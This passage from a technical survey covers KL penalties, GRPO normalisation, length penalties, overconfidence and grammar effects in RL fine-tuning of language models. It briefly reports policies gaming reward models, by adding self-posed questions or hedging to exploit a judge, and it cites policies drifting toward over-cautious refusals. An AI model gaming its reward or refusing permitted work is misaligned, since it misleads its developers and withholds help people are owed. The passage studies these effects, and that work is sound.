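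They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with five answers per problem and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. With K3 in the reward, both models partially or completely collapsed at every β. K1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every β except 0.1, and made Qwen unstable at some values, including 1. When Qwen stayed stable, it performed about as well as it did without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable.

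Putting K1 in the reward produced better models than putting K3 in the loss. The table shows the average relative gain at β = 0.05. The tests outside mathematics were college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | Gain in mathematics | Gain outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the gain to the unbiased gradient, and some further runs support this explanation. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss restores the missing part of the gradient, and in a shorter comparison on Qwen this also outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

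But these comparisons hold β equal, and the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts. In the 90/10 example, K3 in the loss pulls the policy toward the reference twice as strongly as it should. Lower values of β gave better results with both stable versions, so K3 may have done worse partly because its penalty was stronger. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal drift and found little difference, though only for policies that stayed close to the reference. None of these studies compared rewards at equal drift for policies far from the reference, which would settle the question.

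The models were also small, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Most of the training was in mathematics. On a code-reasoning task with a 4-billion-parameter model and answers of up to 4,096 tokens, training without a KL penalty did best. The penalty was more useful when the answers came from an outdated copy of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. In those tests, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty, even though all four versions have biased gradients in that setting.

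### Long answers and GRPO's normalisation

For answers of many tokens, K1 in the reward penalizes each token for its own drift and for the drift of every token after it. This is correct for the divergence between whole answers, because an early token affects what the policy generates later. Putting the penalty in the loss instead penalizes each token only for its own drift.

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) think it should omit them in long reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. An earlier method that penalises whole answers averaged 10.6 percent across seven question sets, compared with 31.2 percent for ordinary GRPO. These results compare two complete methods, so where the penalty is placed may not explain the whole gap.

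Their own method uses a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. It also replaces the sampled estimate with an exact calculation over the 32 most likely tokens at each position, plus a sample from the rest. With this calculation, forward KL scored 42.3 percent and reverse KL 36.4 percent, although reverse KL caught up when they added a term that raises entropy. So the forward direction of K3 in the loss is not necessarily a disadvantage, even if developers did not intend it.

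The results in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* conflict more directly with those of Shah and colleagues. Putting the KL penalty in the reward made training collapse on all three Qwen3 models tested (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters). The likely reason is that Shah and colleagues only compared each answer's score with the average of the others, whereas GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

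Suppose four answers are all correct and their KL estimates are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 0.001, their scores differ by a few thousandths. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as with β = 1. In such groups the size of β has no effect, and even a tiny penalty causes a full-sized update.

The paper's remedy is to compute the advantage from the correctness reward alone, then subtract β times the sum of the K1 estimates from the current token to the end of the response. The results are mixed compared with using K3 in the loss. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 45 percent of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 22 percent using K3. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 42 percent, compared with 51 percent using K3.

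### Summing or averaging over tokens

A KL penalty summed over tokens grows with the length of the answer. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, and both drift from the reference by 0.01 per token. The sums are 1 and 10. With β = 0.1 in the reward, the short answer loses 0.1 points and the long one loses 1, which is the full reward for a correct answer. The sum therefore acts much like an explicit length penalty, although nobody chose its size. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives both answers the same penalty of 0.001. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that long answers accumulate disproportionately more divergence, so the summed penalty can grow faster than length.

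This pressure would disappear if training reached the exact optimum. At that optimum, two answers with equal rewards have the same total log-ratio to the reference regardless of length, so the longer one drifts less per token. The pressure arises when drift per token is similar everywhere, for instance because training has changed the model's style throughout.

When the KL penalty is summed over tokens and added to the loss, a 1,000-token answer contributes ten times as much pull towards the reference model as a 100-token answer with the same drift per token. This doesn't directly make long answers less likely than short ones.

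*Distill Where the Student Goes* uses the mean so that one β works across answers of different lengths, but acknowledges that the mean and the sum are different objectives when length varies. When the penalty is part of the reward, using the mean can even favour long answers, because a policy can lower the mean by adding text that the reference would also have written.

Experiments confirm that a KL penalty can limit answer length. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason before translating from English to Chinese, with three runs per setting. Without a penalty, answers first became shorter and then tended to grow. A K3 penalty with β = 0.01 limited this growth. It had little effect on translation quality, and the model had made most of its quality gains before its answers became much longer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via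 Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that answers approached the maximum length under PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and were shorter with a KL penalty.

Neither experiment compared summing the KL penalty over tokens with averaging it. Any penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference will also tend to keep its answers near their original length, so it is unclear how much of the restraint on length came from summing.

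## Length penalties and accuracy in reasoning models

A KL penalty restrains the length of answers only as a by-product. Many developers also penalise length directly, especially in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Accuracy often falls as a result. By the definition in the first section, this is a price and not a distortion, because accuracy is the main score. But the price can be higher than the shortening requires, since a length penalty can make training suppress correct answers. (The next section covers its effects on confidence and style.)

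### Why developers penalise length

The most obvious reason to penalize length is that long reasoning takes more compute. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of about 12,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that several of these studies start from. Some of this text is repetition. In preliminary experiments for *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), Tan, Gao and colleagues found that about one answer in ten repeated itself so much that it became abnormally long.

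Some reward models also favour long answers. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO against such a reward model. The policy learned to add its own questions and answer them too. A length penalty, together with a KL coefficient ten times as large, stopped this. On a Russian chat benchmark, this model scored 86.0 with 1,220 tokens per answer, compared with 85.1 and 2,064 tokens for a model trained with DPO. With the length penalty but without the larger KL coefficient, the score was 82.7. Here the penalty corrected a flaw in the reward, and the shorter answers were no worse.

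### Common forms

The simplest penalty is linear:

reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

With γ = 0.001, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns no more than a wrong one.

Other penalties compare an answer's length with a reference length. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the median length of the correct answers in the group as a target and penalizes longer answers by λ × (length − target) / target. Tsymboi and colleagues use the length of a larger model's answer to the same prompt as the reference.

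A third design applies no penalty until an answer approaches the maximum length. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, set the maximum at 16,000 tokens and raise the penalty from 0 to 1 over the last 2,000. An answer of 14,000 tokens therefore has no penalty, and one of 15,000 has a penalty of 0.5.

### A group of four answers

Suppose GRPO samples two correct answers, of 200 and 800 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 100 and 300. With the linear penalty and γ = 0.001, the rewards are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. The long correct answer falls below this average, so training makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of the advantages but not their signs.

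The alternative is to add two separately computed advantages. The first compares correctness across the whole group, and the second compares length among only the correct answers, which average 500 tokens.

| Answer | Advantage from single reward | Correctness advantage | Length advantage | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | −0.05 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
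| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Correctness now determines which answers gain probability, and length affects only how much they gain, so both correct answers gain and the shorter one gains more. However, a correct answer can still lose probability if it is long enough. If the longer answer had 1,400 tokens, its length advantage would be −0.6 and its total advantage −0.1.

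Peng and colleagues call the fault in the single reward "dilution of the length baseline." Wrong answers receive no length penalty, so they lower the group's average penalty. In effect, training compares each correct answer's length with a baseline of 250 tokens instead of 500.

Some algebra shows what this does. Let p be the share of correct answers in the group and m their average length. The advantage of a correct answer is then

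single reward: (1 − p) × (1 − γm) − γ × (length − m)

separate advantages: (1 − p) − γ × (length − m)

Dilution reduces the credit for being correct, in this example by half. It does not change how strongly training prefers the shorter of two correct answers, because the length terms are identical. Peng and colleagues expect the most harm on hard problems, where few answers are correct. But the credit for correctness is also largest there, and if a group has only one correct answer, that answer gets a negative advantage only if its own reward is negative. Long correct answers are more likely to get a negative advantage when most of the group is correct, because 1 − p is then small.

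Tan and colleagues notice the same sign error and correct it after computing the advantages. They raise the advantage of every correct answer to at least the smallest positive advantage in the group, and they cap the advantage of wrong answers at zero. In the example, both correct answers end up with an advantage of 0.55, so training on this group no longer favors the shorter one.

The second fault that Peng and colleagues name is that the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. If a problem takes 1,200 tokens to solve, a correct answer gets a reward of −0.2, which is less than a wrong one gets, so the penalty encourages the model to give up. On an easy problem, cutting an answer from 100 tokens to 50 raises the reward by only 0.05, which gives the model little incentive to shorten it.

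Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA) addresses both faults. It measures how many standard deviations each correct answer's length lies above or below the average for correct answers, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and compares that value with those of the other correct answers. It then multiplies this length advantage by the share of correct answers, so the pressure to shorten answers is weak on hard problems. With a coefficient of 0.2, the two correct answers in the example have advantages of about 0.71 and 0.62. As a side effect of the standardisation, a difference of 6 tokens counts as much as one of 600 when a group has only two correct answers.

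### Length pressure inside GRPO

GRPO can influence answer length even without a length penalty. Its standard objective averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the group of answers. Apart from clipping, this has the same effect as dividing each answer's advantage by its length.

With correctness as the only reward, the four answers have advantages of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. After division by length, the short correct answer has 0.0025 and the long one 0.0006, while the short wrong answer has −0.005 and the long one −0.0017. Training therefore reinforces the short correct answer four times as strongly as the long one, and discourages the short wrong answer three times as strongly as the long one. This pushes the model towards shorter answers on problems it mostly solves and towards longer wrong answers on problems it mostly fails.

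Tan and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives every token the same base weight. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that two of the experiments below use, still averages over each answer separately.

### Difficulty-aware penalties

Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems and tested them on four sets of mathematics questions. The table shows the DeepSeek model's accuracy, with average token counts in brackets.

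| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 85.1% (1,921) | 25.0% (11,202) | 68.1% (6,061) |
| Linear penalty | 76.1% (421) | 23.3% (10,160) | 64.6% (4,747) |
| DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 26.5% (9,616) | 68.5% (4,908) |

The linear penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest test, where answers lost nearly four fifths of their length. The other model's accuracy fell ten points there. This doesn't fit the idea that a fixed penalty mainly hurts accuracy on hard problems. The training set contained only competition problems, so the models apparently learned to shorten their answers in general, including on easier questions. The comparison is imperfect because the run with the linear penalty used GRPO and the other two used RLOO, a related method that compares each answer with the average of the others.

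Removing one part of DDCA at a time gives better evidence. Without the adjustment for difficulty, accuracy on AIME fell from 26.5 to 21.9 percent, the same as before training. When the researchers kept that adjustment but compared lengths across the whole group, accuracy fell only to 25.4 percent, though answers were about 1,500 tokens longer. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, all three versions scored within 0.3 points of one another. The evidence is therefore stronger for the difficulty mismatch than for dilution, which seems to have lengthened answers more than it reduced accuracy.

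Pardinas and colleagues tested a similar idea on a 15-billion-parameter model, which they trained on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calls. They multiplied the penalty on each correct answer by the share of correct answers in its group. If two of eight answers are correct, the penalty on those two is a quarter of its normal size. Wrong and unfinished answers always receive the full penalty.

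| Test | Before training | Fixed penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% (16,600) | 71.7% (11,100) | 78.3% (11,300) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 68.8% (10,500) | 68.9% (4,500) | 69.8% (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4% (3,500) | 75.6% (1,500) | 77.3% (1,900) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.4% (14,900) | 67.7% (7,000) | 70.8% (7,400) |

The difficulty-aware version was more accurate on all four tests. The most striking gain was 6.6 points on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, and five of medium difficulty account for about four fifths of the net gain. On the six hardest, accuracy rose from 10 to 22 percent and correct answers became about 1,500 tokens longer, as intended. The researchers grouped the problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them. Some of that model's low scores will have been bad luck, which exaggerates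 the improvement on the harder problems. The experiment included no run without a length penalty, so it cannot show how much the penalty itself reduced accuracy.

The Xiaomi rule from the first section is a cruder version of the same idea. It applies the penalty only when enough answers in a group are correct.

### Stepwise penalties

Li and colleagues vary the penalty within a single answer. They split the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each step. If a correct response exceeds the target length, they divide its total penalty among the steps and give the largest shares to the steps that raised this probability least.

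If an answer has 700 tokens and the target is 500, the total penalty with λ = 1 is 0.4. If the answer has two steps, and the first raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 1 while the second left it unchanged, the first step's share of the penalty might be 0.11 and the second's 0.29.

The researchers compared several versions on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with 16 attempts per problem. All the versions below also rewarded steps for progress.

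| Length penalty | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five tests | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 24.3% | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Fixed charge per step | 25.2% | 20.6% | 49.1% | 2,250 |
| Total spread evenly | 32.9% | 25.4% | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Total weighted by progress | 33.9% | 23.3% | 53.4% | 3,486 |

The fixed penalty clearly lowered accuracy on AIME. It also made answers less than half as long as the evenly spread penalty did, so some of the loss may come from its strength. Weighting the penalty by progress matched the average accuracy of an even spread with a quarter fewer tokens, though accuracy was higher in one of the two AIME results and lower in the other.

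One weakness of the method is that it would assign a large share of the penalty to necessary steps that don't make the correct answer more probable, such as ruling out a wrong approach.

### A loss on long documents

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, found greater harm outside mathematics. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to apply rules and facts from long documents and tested it on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which an answer counts only if it meets every point on a checklist. Reinforcement learning improved the score but made the reasoning and answers much longer, and the model failed somewhat more often on checklist points that forbade inventing things. They therefore added a length penalty that starts at 8,000 tokens and removes the whole reward at 16,000.

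| Model | CL-bench accuracy | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8% | 7,626 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning, no length penalty | 24.6% | 10,481 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning, length penalty | 20.91% | 4,012 tokens |

With the length penalty, the model did worse than before reinforcement learning. Its median answer length fell to about half the length at which the penalty begins, so the model shortened many answers besides its longest ones. It probably learned to stop earlier in general, like the models that became too brief on GSM8K.

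The loss of 3.7 points compared with unpenalised training is fairly convincing. The drop of 1.9 points below the starting model is less certain, because it amounts to about 36 tasks in a single run. Wu and colleagues tried only one version of the penalty, and a milder one might have kept more of the gain.

### How much of the text is redundant

Shortening reasoning does no harm if it removes only padding. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the sentence in which a model first reaches its final answer and treats all later reasoning as redundant. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this later reasoning made up about 40 percent of the total, whether the answer was right or wrong. On MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one in about 96 percent of cases, so further checking rarely changes the result. The revisions in the other 4 percent still matter when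 methods differ by only one or two points.

The penalty applies only to this tail. At 0.0002 per token, a typical tail of 1,400 tokens lowers the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.72. The model's answers became 53 percent shorter, and its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 44.7 to 52.0 percent. Every other shortening method in the comparison also improved average accuracy.

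Pardinas and colleagues likewise found that much of the text was unnecessary. On AIME, their trained model took about as many reasoning steps as before but used roughly 35 percent fewer tokens per step. The share of steps that added nothing fell from 21 to 14 percent.

However, Chang and colleagues cut every answer off at 8,192 tokens, which puts models that write long answers at a disadvantage. Under this limit, the original 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 37.7 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, and their version with shorter answers solved 44.0 percent. Li and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and measured 52.3 percent for the original. The version with shorter answers used only about 3,000 tokens on average, so a higher limit would probably help it much less. This comparison across studies is rough, but the apparent gain of six points may actually be a loss of about eight. DLER,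 a rival method in the same comparison, came much closer to the original's full accuracy, solving 51.3 percent with less than a third of the tokens.

A claim that shortening does not reduce accuracy also depends on the baseline. Reinforcement learning usually raises accuracy, so a model trained with a length penalty can be more accurate than it was before training but less accurate than it would have been without the penalty. Tan and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 49.6 to 52.7 percent while shortening its answers by 38 percent, but ordinary GRPO reached 55.0 percent. On two easier tests, their method did slightly better than GRPO.

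DDCA and the stepwise penalty meet this stricter standard on average. Compared with training without a length penalty, DDCA used 19 percent fewer tokens and the stepwise penalty 39 percent fewer, and neither reduced average accuracy. Both results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model tested only on mathematics.

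## Length penalties, confidence and grammar

Caveats make an answer longer. "It was probably Lima, though I may be confusing it with Quito" has four times as many words as "It was Lima", so a length penalty reduces its reward more, even if both are equally correct. A length penalty can therefore change how sure a model sounds. It can also change the model's accuracy on reasoning tasks and the grammar it prefers.

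### Why a length penalty favours confident answers

The strongest penalty Lamparth and colleagues used subtracted 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, so a 10-token caveat lowered the reward by 0.8 points. Their KL coefficient was β = 0.02. If the reward model scores the answer equally with and without the caveat, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of the plain answer over the hedged one by e⁴⁰. Training stops far short of that optimum, but the penalty pushes toward it.

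Like length penalties, reward models often favor confident wording. Lamparth and colleagues cite one experiment in which stating higher confidence in an otherwise identical answer raised its score, and another in which reward models could score a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one. A caveat can therefore lower an answer's reward both by making it longer and by making it sound less confident.

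They call the general problem reward bias substitution. When a designer reduces the reward for one trait, training can instead strengthen another trait that the reward model also scores highly and that correlates with the first. By the covariance rule in the first section, this depends on how the traits correlate across the policy's own answers to the same prompt. Evidence that models write more when they are uncertain is therefore only suggestive. A model might write longer, more cautious answers to harder questions, even though its longer answers to any single question are no more cautious than its shorter ones.

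Less hedging is sometimes desirable. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, penalises hedging directly because a model can exploit the judge by hedging most of its claims. The penalty applies only above an allowance that grows with caption length, about one to three hedges for 150 to 300 words, so occasional hedges in a long caption are not penalised. An ordinary length penalty has no such allowance and penalises a useful caveat as much as an empty one.

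### The overconfidence experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general-purpose prompts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They did four runs for each penalty, each with a different random seed. Each run took 600 steps, with four answers per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

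They then gave each model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked it to state the probability that its answer was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the answers against the correct ones. As a control, they used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

One of their measures, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

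| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The stronger penalty produced statistically significant changes in answer length, confidence, accuracy, calibration error and AUROC. The weaker penalty also produced a statistically significant drop in length, but its effects on confidence and accuracy were not significant.

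In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to those of the original model, so reinforcement learning against this reward model did not cause the damage by itself.

The gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. About four fifths of the increase came from lower accuracy and one fifth from higher confidence, so "overconfidence" describes the result correctly but can give the wrong impression of its cause.

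The fall in AUROC from 0.72 to 0.65 means that confidence became less informative about which answers are right, and rescaling the stated probabilities would not fix this. If answers given with 84 percent confidence were right 41 percent of the time, a developer could replace 84 with 41. But AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so no rescaling that keeps their order can change it.

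The researchers also tested sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user, by challenging the model's answers and counting how often it abandoned a correct one. The rate showed no clear trend. It was 58 percent without a penalty, 65 percent with the weaker penalty and 60 percent with the stronger one.

A separate analysis had given some reason to expect an increase. It covered 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. After adjusting for model and prompt, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. Endorsing someone's behaviour is different from abandoning a correct answer, so the two findings don't conflict. But they show that a correlation with length in one setting is a poor guide to what a penalty will do in another.

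### Other explanations for the lost accuracy

The steady MMLU score suggests that the model did not lose knowledge in general. But it is a weak control for the effect of brevity, because an MMLU answer is a single letter, which a length penalty can't shorten. The penalty may have taught the model to leave out text that helps it recall a fact. In that case, brevity itself would lower accuracy, and the rise in confidence would be a separate effect.

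Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether training came to rely more on confidence. They suggest checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that state higher confidence when the prompt and answer length are the same.

The penalised models may also have declined more questions, and a grader would presumably mark a refusal as wrong. The researchers did not measure refusals. They consider an increase unlikely, but they cite a study by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with the same kind of penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals. The rise in stated confidence is some evidence against an increase here, but counting the refusals would settle the question.

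The size of the drop is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The random choice of 1,000 questions accounts for only about 0.03 on either side, so most of the width must come from differences between the four runs. One or two runs may have deteriorated much more than the others.

The 256-token limit is close to the average answer length of 204 tokens, so training probably cut off many answers even without a penalty. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of length pressure, and the effect could be larger or smaller for models without a length limit. It also used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

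### Removing a bias or moving it

Lamparth and colleagues sort the results of correcting a reward by whether the true quality of the trained policy's answers rises or falls, and whether the average of any other spurious trait in those answers changes. A spurious trait is one that the true reward doesn't depend on.

| True quality | Other spurious traits stay put | Another spurious trait moves |
|---|---|---|
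| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They place the run with the stronger penalty in the bottom right cell, using TriviaQA accuracy to measure quality. If they had used MMLU instead, the same run would have counted as neutral substitution.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking how often it prefers the better of two. The theorem mentioned in the first section shows that no score of this kind can reliably distinguish these outcomes. Its proof is an example with three abstract traits, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction subtracts length.

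In the fixed test set, the three traits are uncorrelated. Four reference policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two traits in their own answers. If the traits follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the correction changes the optimal policy as follows:

change in average confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in average quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β

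With β = 1, the four cases are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers, rewards and correction are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them is the same. Knowing the true quality of every test answer doesn't help tell the cases apart, because the test set contains no information about which traits go together in the policy's answers. In this example confidence falls or stays the same, but it would rise by 0.5 if its correlation with length were −0.5.

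The proof depends on a test set that differs from what the reference policy writes. If the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known, weighting each answer by exp(reward/β) gives an estimate of what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

Fixed test sets still have some use despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies performed after reinforcement learning. Developers can use a benchmark to help choose between reward models, but not to certify that a correction worked.

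### Traits to measure after training

A second theorem is that measurements on the policies trained with and without the correction are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the outcomes. The theorem is hard to apply in practice because someone has to measure true quality and list the spurious traits in advance.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and suggest also tracking formatting and hedging words. A short training run is enough for the test, or a developer can generate many answers and keep the one with the highest reward. They advise repeating the test with a second reference policy from a different model family, since the same correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another. They also recommend reporting the spread of the rewards before and after the correction, because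 a change in reward scale acts like a change in β.

If quality falls, the recommended next step is to try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful, and changing its strength will not fix the problem.

Even a complete set of measurements supports only the claim that no measured trait changed on average. A model could still have become more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

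### A test of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied two corrections for length bias to five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. The other, by Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that represents length and removes it. For each prompt, a small Llama model generated 64 answers, and the corrected reward model selected the one it scored highest.

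On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the curve-fitting method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In three of the five reward models, this correlation went from positive to negative, so shorter answers tended to score higher.

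The two correlations can differ because prompts differ. Suppose hard prompts get long answers with low scores, and easy prompts get short answers with high scores. Longer answers then score lower overall, even if the reward model gives the longer of any two answers to the same prompt a higher score. A correction based on the overall correlation would reward length and increase the advantage longer answers already have within each prompt. GRPO and selecting the best of 64 answers both compare only answers to the same prompt.

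The effects on quality were mixed. Against answers chosen by the uncorrected reward models, the curve-fitting method did significantly better for two models and significantly worse for two, always by less than two percentage points. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. The other correction reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models on AlpacaEval. It won 51.5 to 54.4 percent of comparisons for four of them and 46.2 percent for the fifth.

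This comparison somewhat favours the second method. Its developers estimated the length direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, which matches the test, and Fein and Lamparth are among those developers. The researchers also left the curve-fitting method at one standard setting. They tracked no traits other than length, so the test shows that a correction can look successful and still reduce quality, but not that the bias moved to another trait.

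Their survey of 30 published corrections found the same gap in the evidence. With five of the corrections, quality fell in at least one setting, counting the two from the re-test. For twelve others, studies reported better answers from the trained policy but did not measure enough other traits to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, studies either did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy or did not measure it. No study measured the policy's confidence. Many of these corrections may work well, but the published results can't establish this.

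### A grammar experiment

A model can also shorten an answer by choosing a shorter construction for the same content. English speakers can say "the book that the professor wrote" or "the book the professor wrote", and they tend to include "that" when the words after it are harder to predict. A penalty on tokens discourages the extra word whether or not it helps the reader.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald tested the effect in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. A program gave 1 point for a correct sentence and subtracted λ for each token. It counted both variants of a construction as correct, so the correctness reward favored neither.

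Training covered three constructions in which one variant was a token shorter: "the book (that) the professor wrote", "knew (that) the answer was wrong", and "gave his wife a gift" versus "gave a gift to his wife". A fourth, "picked up the book" versus "picked the book up", served as a control because its variants have the same length. The researchers used λ = 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, each with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.04, and ran every combination three times.

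When two correct sentences differ in length by one token, the exact solution for the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of the shorter one by exp(λ/β). If the original model gives both the same probability, the three positive values of λ raise the shorter sentence's share to 56, 68 and 92 percent. These numbers are only a guide because the code put the K3 estimate in the loss, but the measured preference also rose gradually with λ.

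Without the KL penalty, there is no such balance. Every run with a positive λ, even the smallest, ended up choosing the shorter variant almost always. For the two constructions with an optional "that", the rate was above 98 percent.

The runs with neither penalty help explain why. Their preference for the shorter variant ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the random seed. So a model could settle on one variant without any length pressure, much as it did in the collapse between equally good answers described earlier. The length penalty made the outcome consistent across seeds, but it was not the only reason the model lost variety.

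Clark and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. As with a KL penalty in the reward, that division would give a length coefficient of λ = 0.01 as strong an effect as λ = 0.1 in groups where every sentence is correct. A small length coefficient in a standard GRPO run may therefore influence style more than its size suggests.

### How far the habit spread

The researchers next tested six constructions that the model had not been trained on. Two of them, "sure (that) the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so (that) we could follow along", closely resembled the trained ones. In both, the preference for leaving out "that" grew with the penalty.

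| More distant construction | Tokens saved | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "the old house's roof" / "the roof of the old house" | 1 | Shifted to the shorter variant, only without KL |
| "all the cookies" / "all of the cookies" | 1 | No shift, but the original model already nearly always chose the shorter variant |
| "to catch the train" / "in order to catch the train" | 2 | No shift |
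| "a falling branch hit it" / "it was hit by a falling branch" | Usually 2 | No shift |

A general preference for brevity should have affected the last two most, because they save the most tokens. The results fit a narrower habit better. The model seems to have learned to drop "that" and perhaps to avoid some prepositional phrases. The "all of" case can't count for or against either explanation, because it had almost no room to change.

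The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar, but nobody tested whether readers find the resulting sentences harder to understand. The researchers also did not report whether the model still varied its choice of form with context, as people do. The changed forms are all ordinary English, and most readers would hardly notice a missing "that" in a short sentence.

### Evidence from frontier models

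The same paper compares text from 14 models with human writing and with paraphrases of the models' own text, made by translating it into Japanese and back. These results are correlational. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word combinations than people did, and more sentences in which a thing does something only a person or animal normally does, such as a conversation "eating its own tail". Most of them also left out the optional "that" more often than the paraphrases did.

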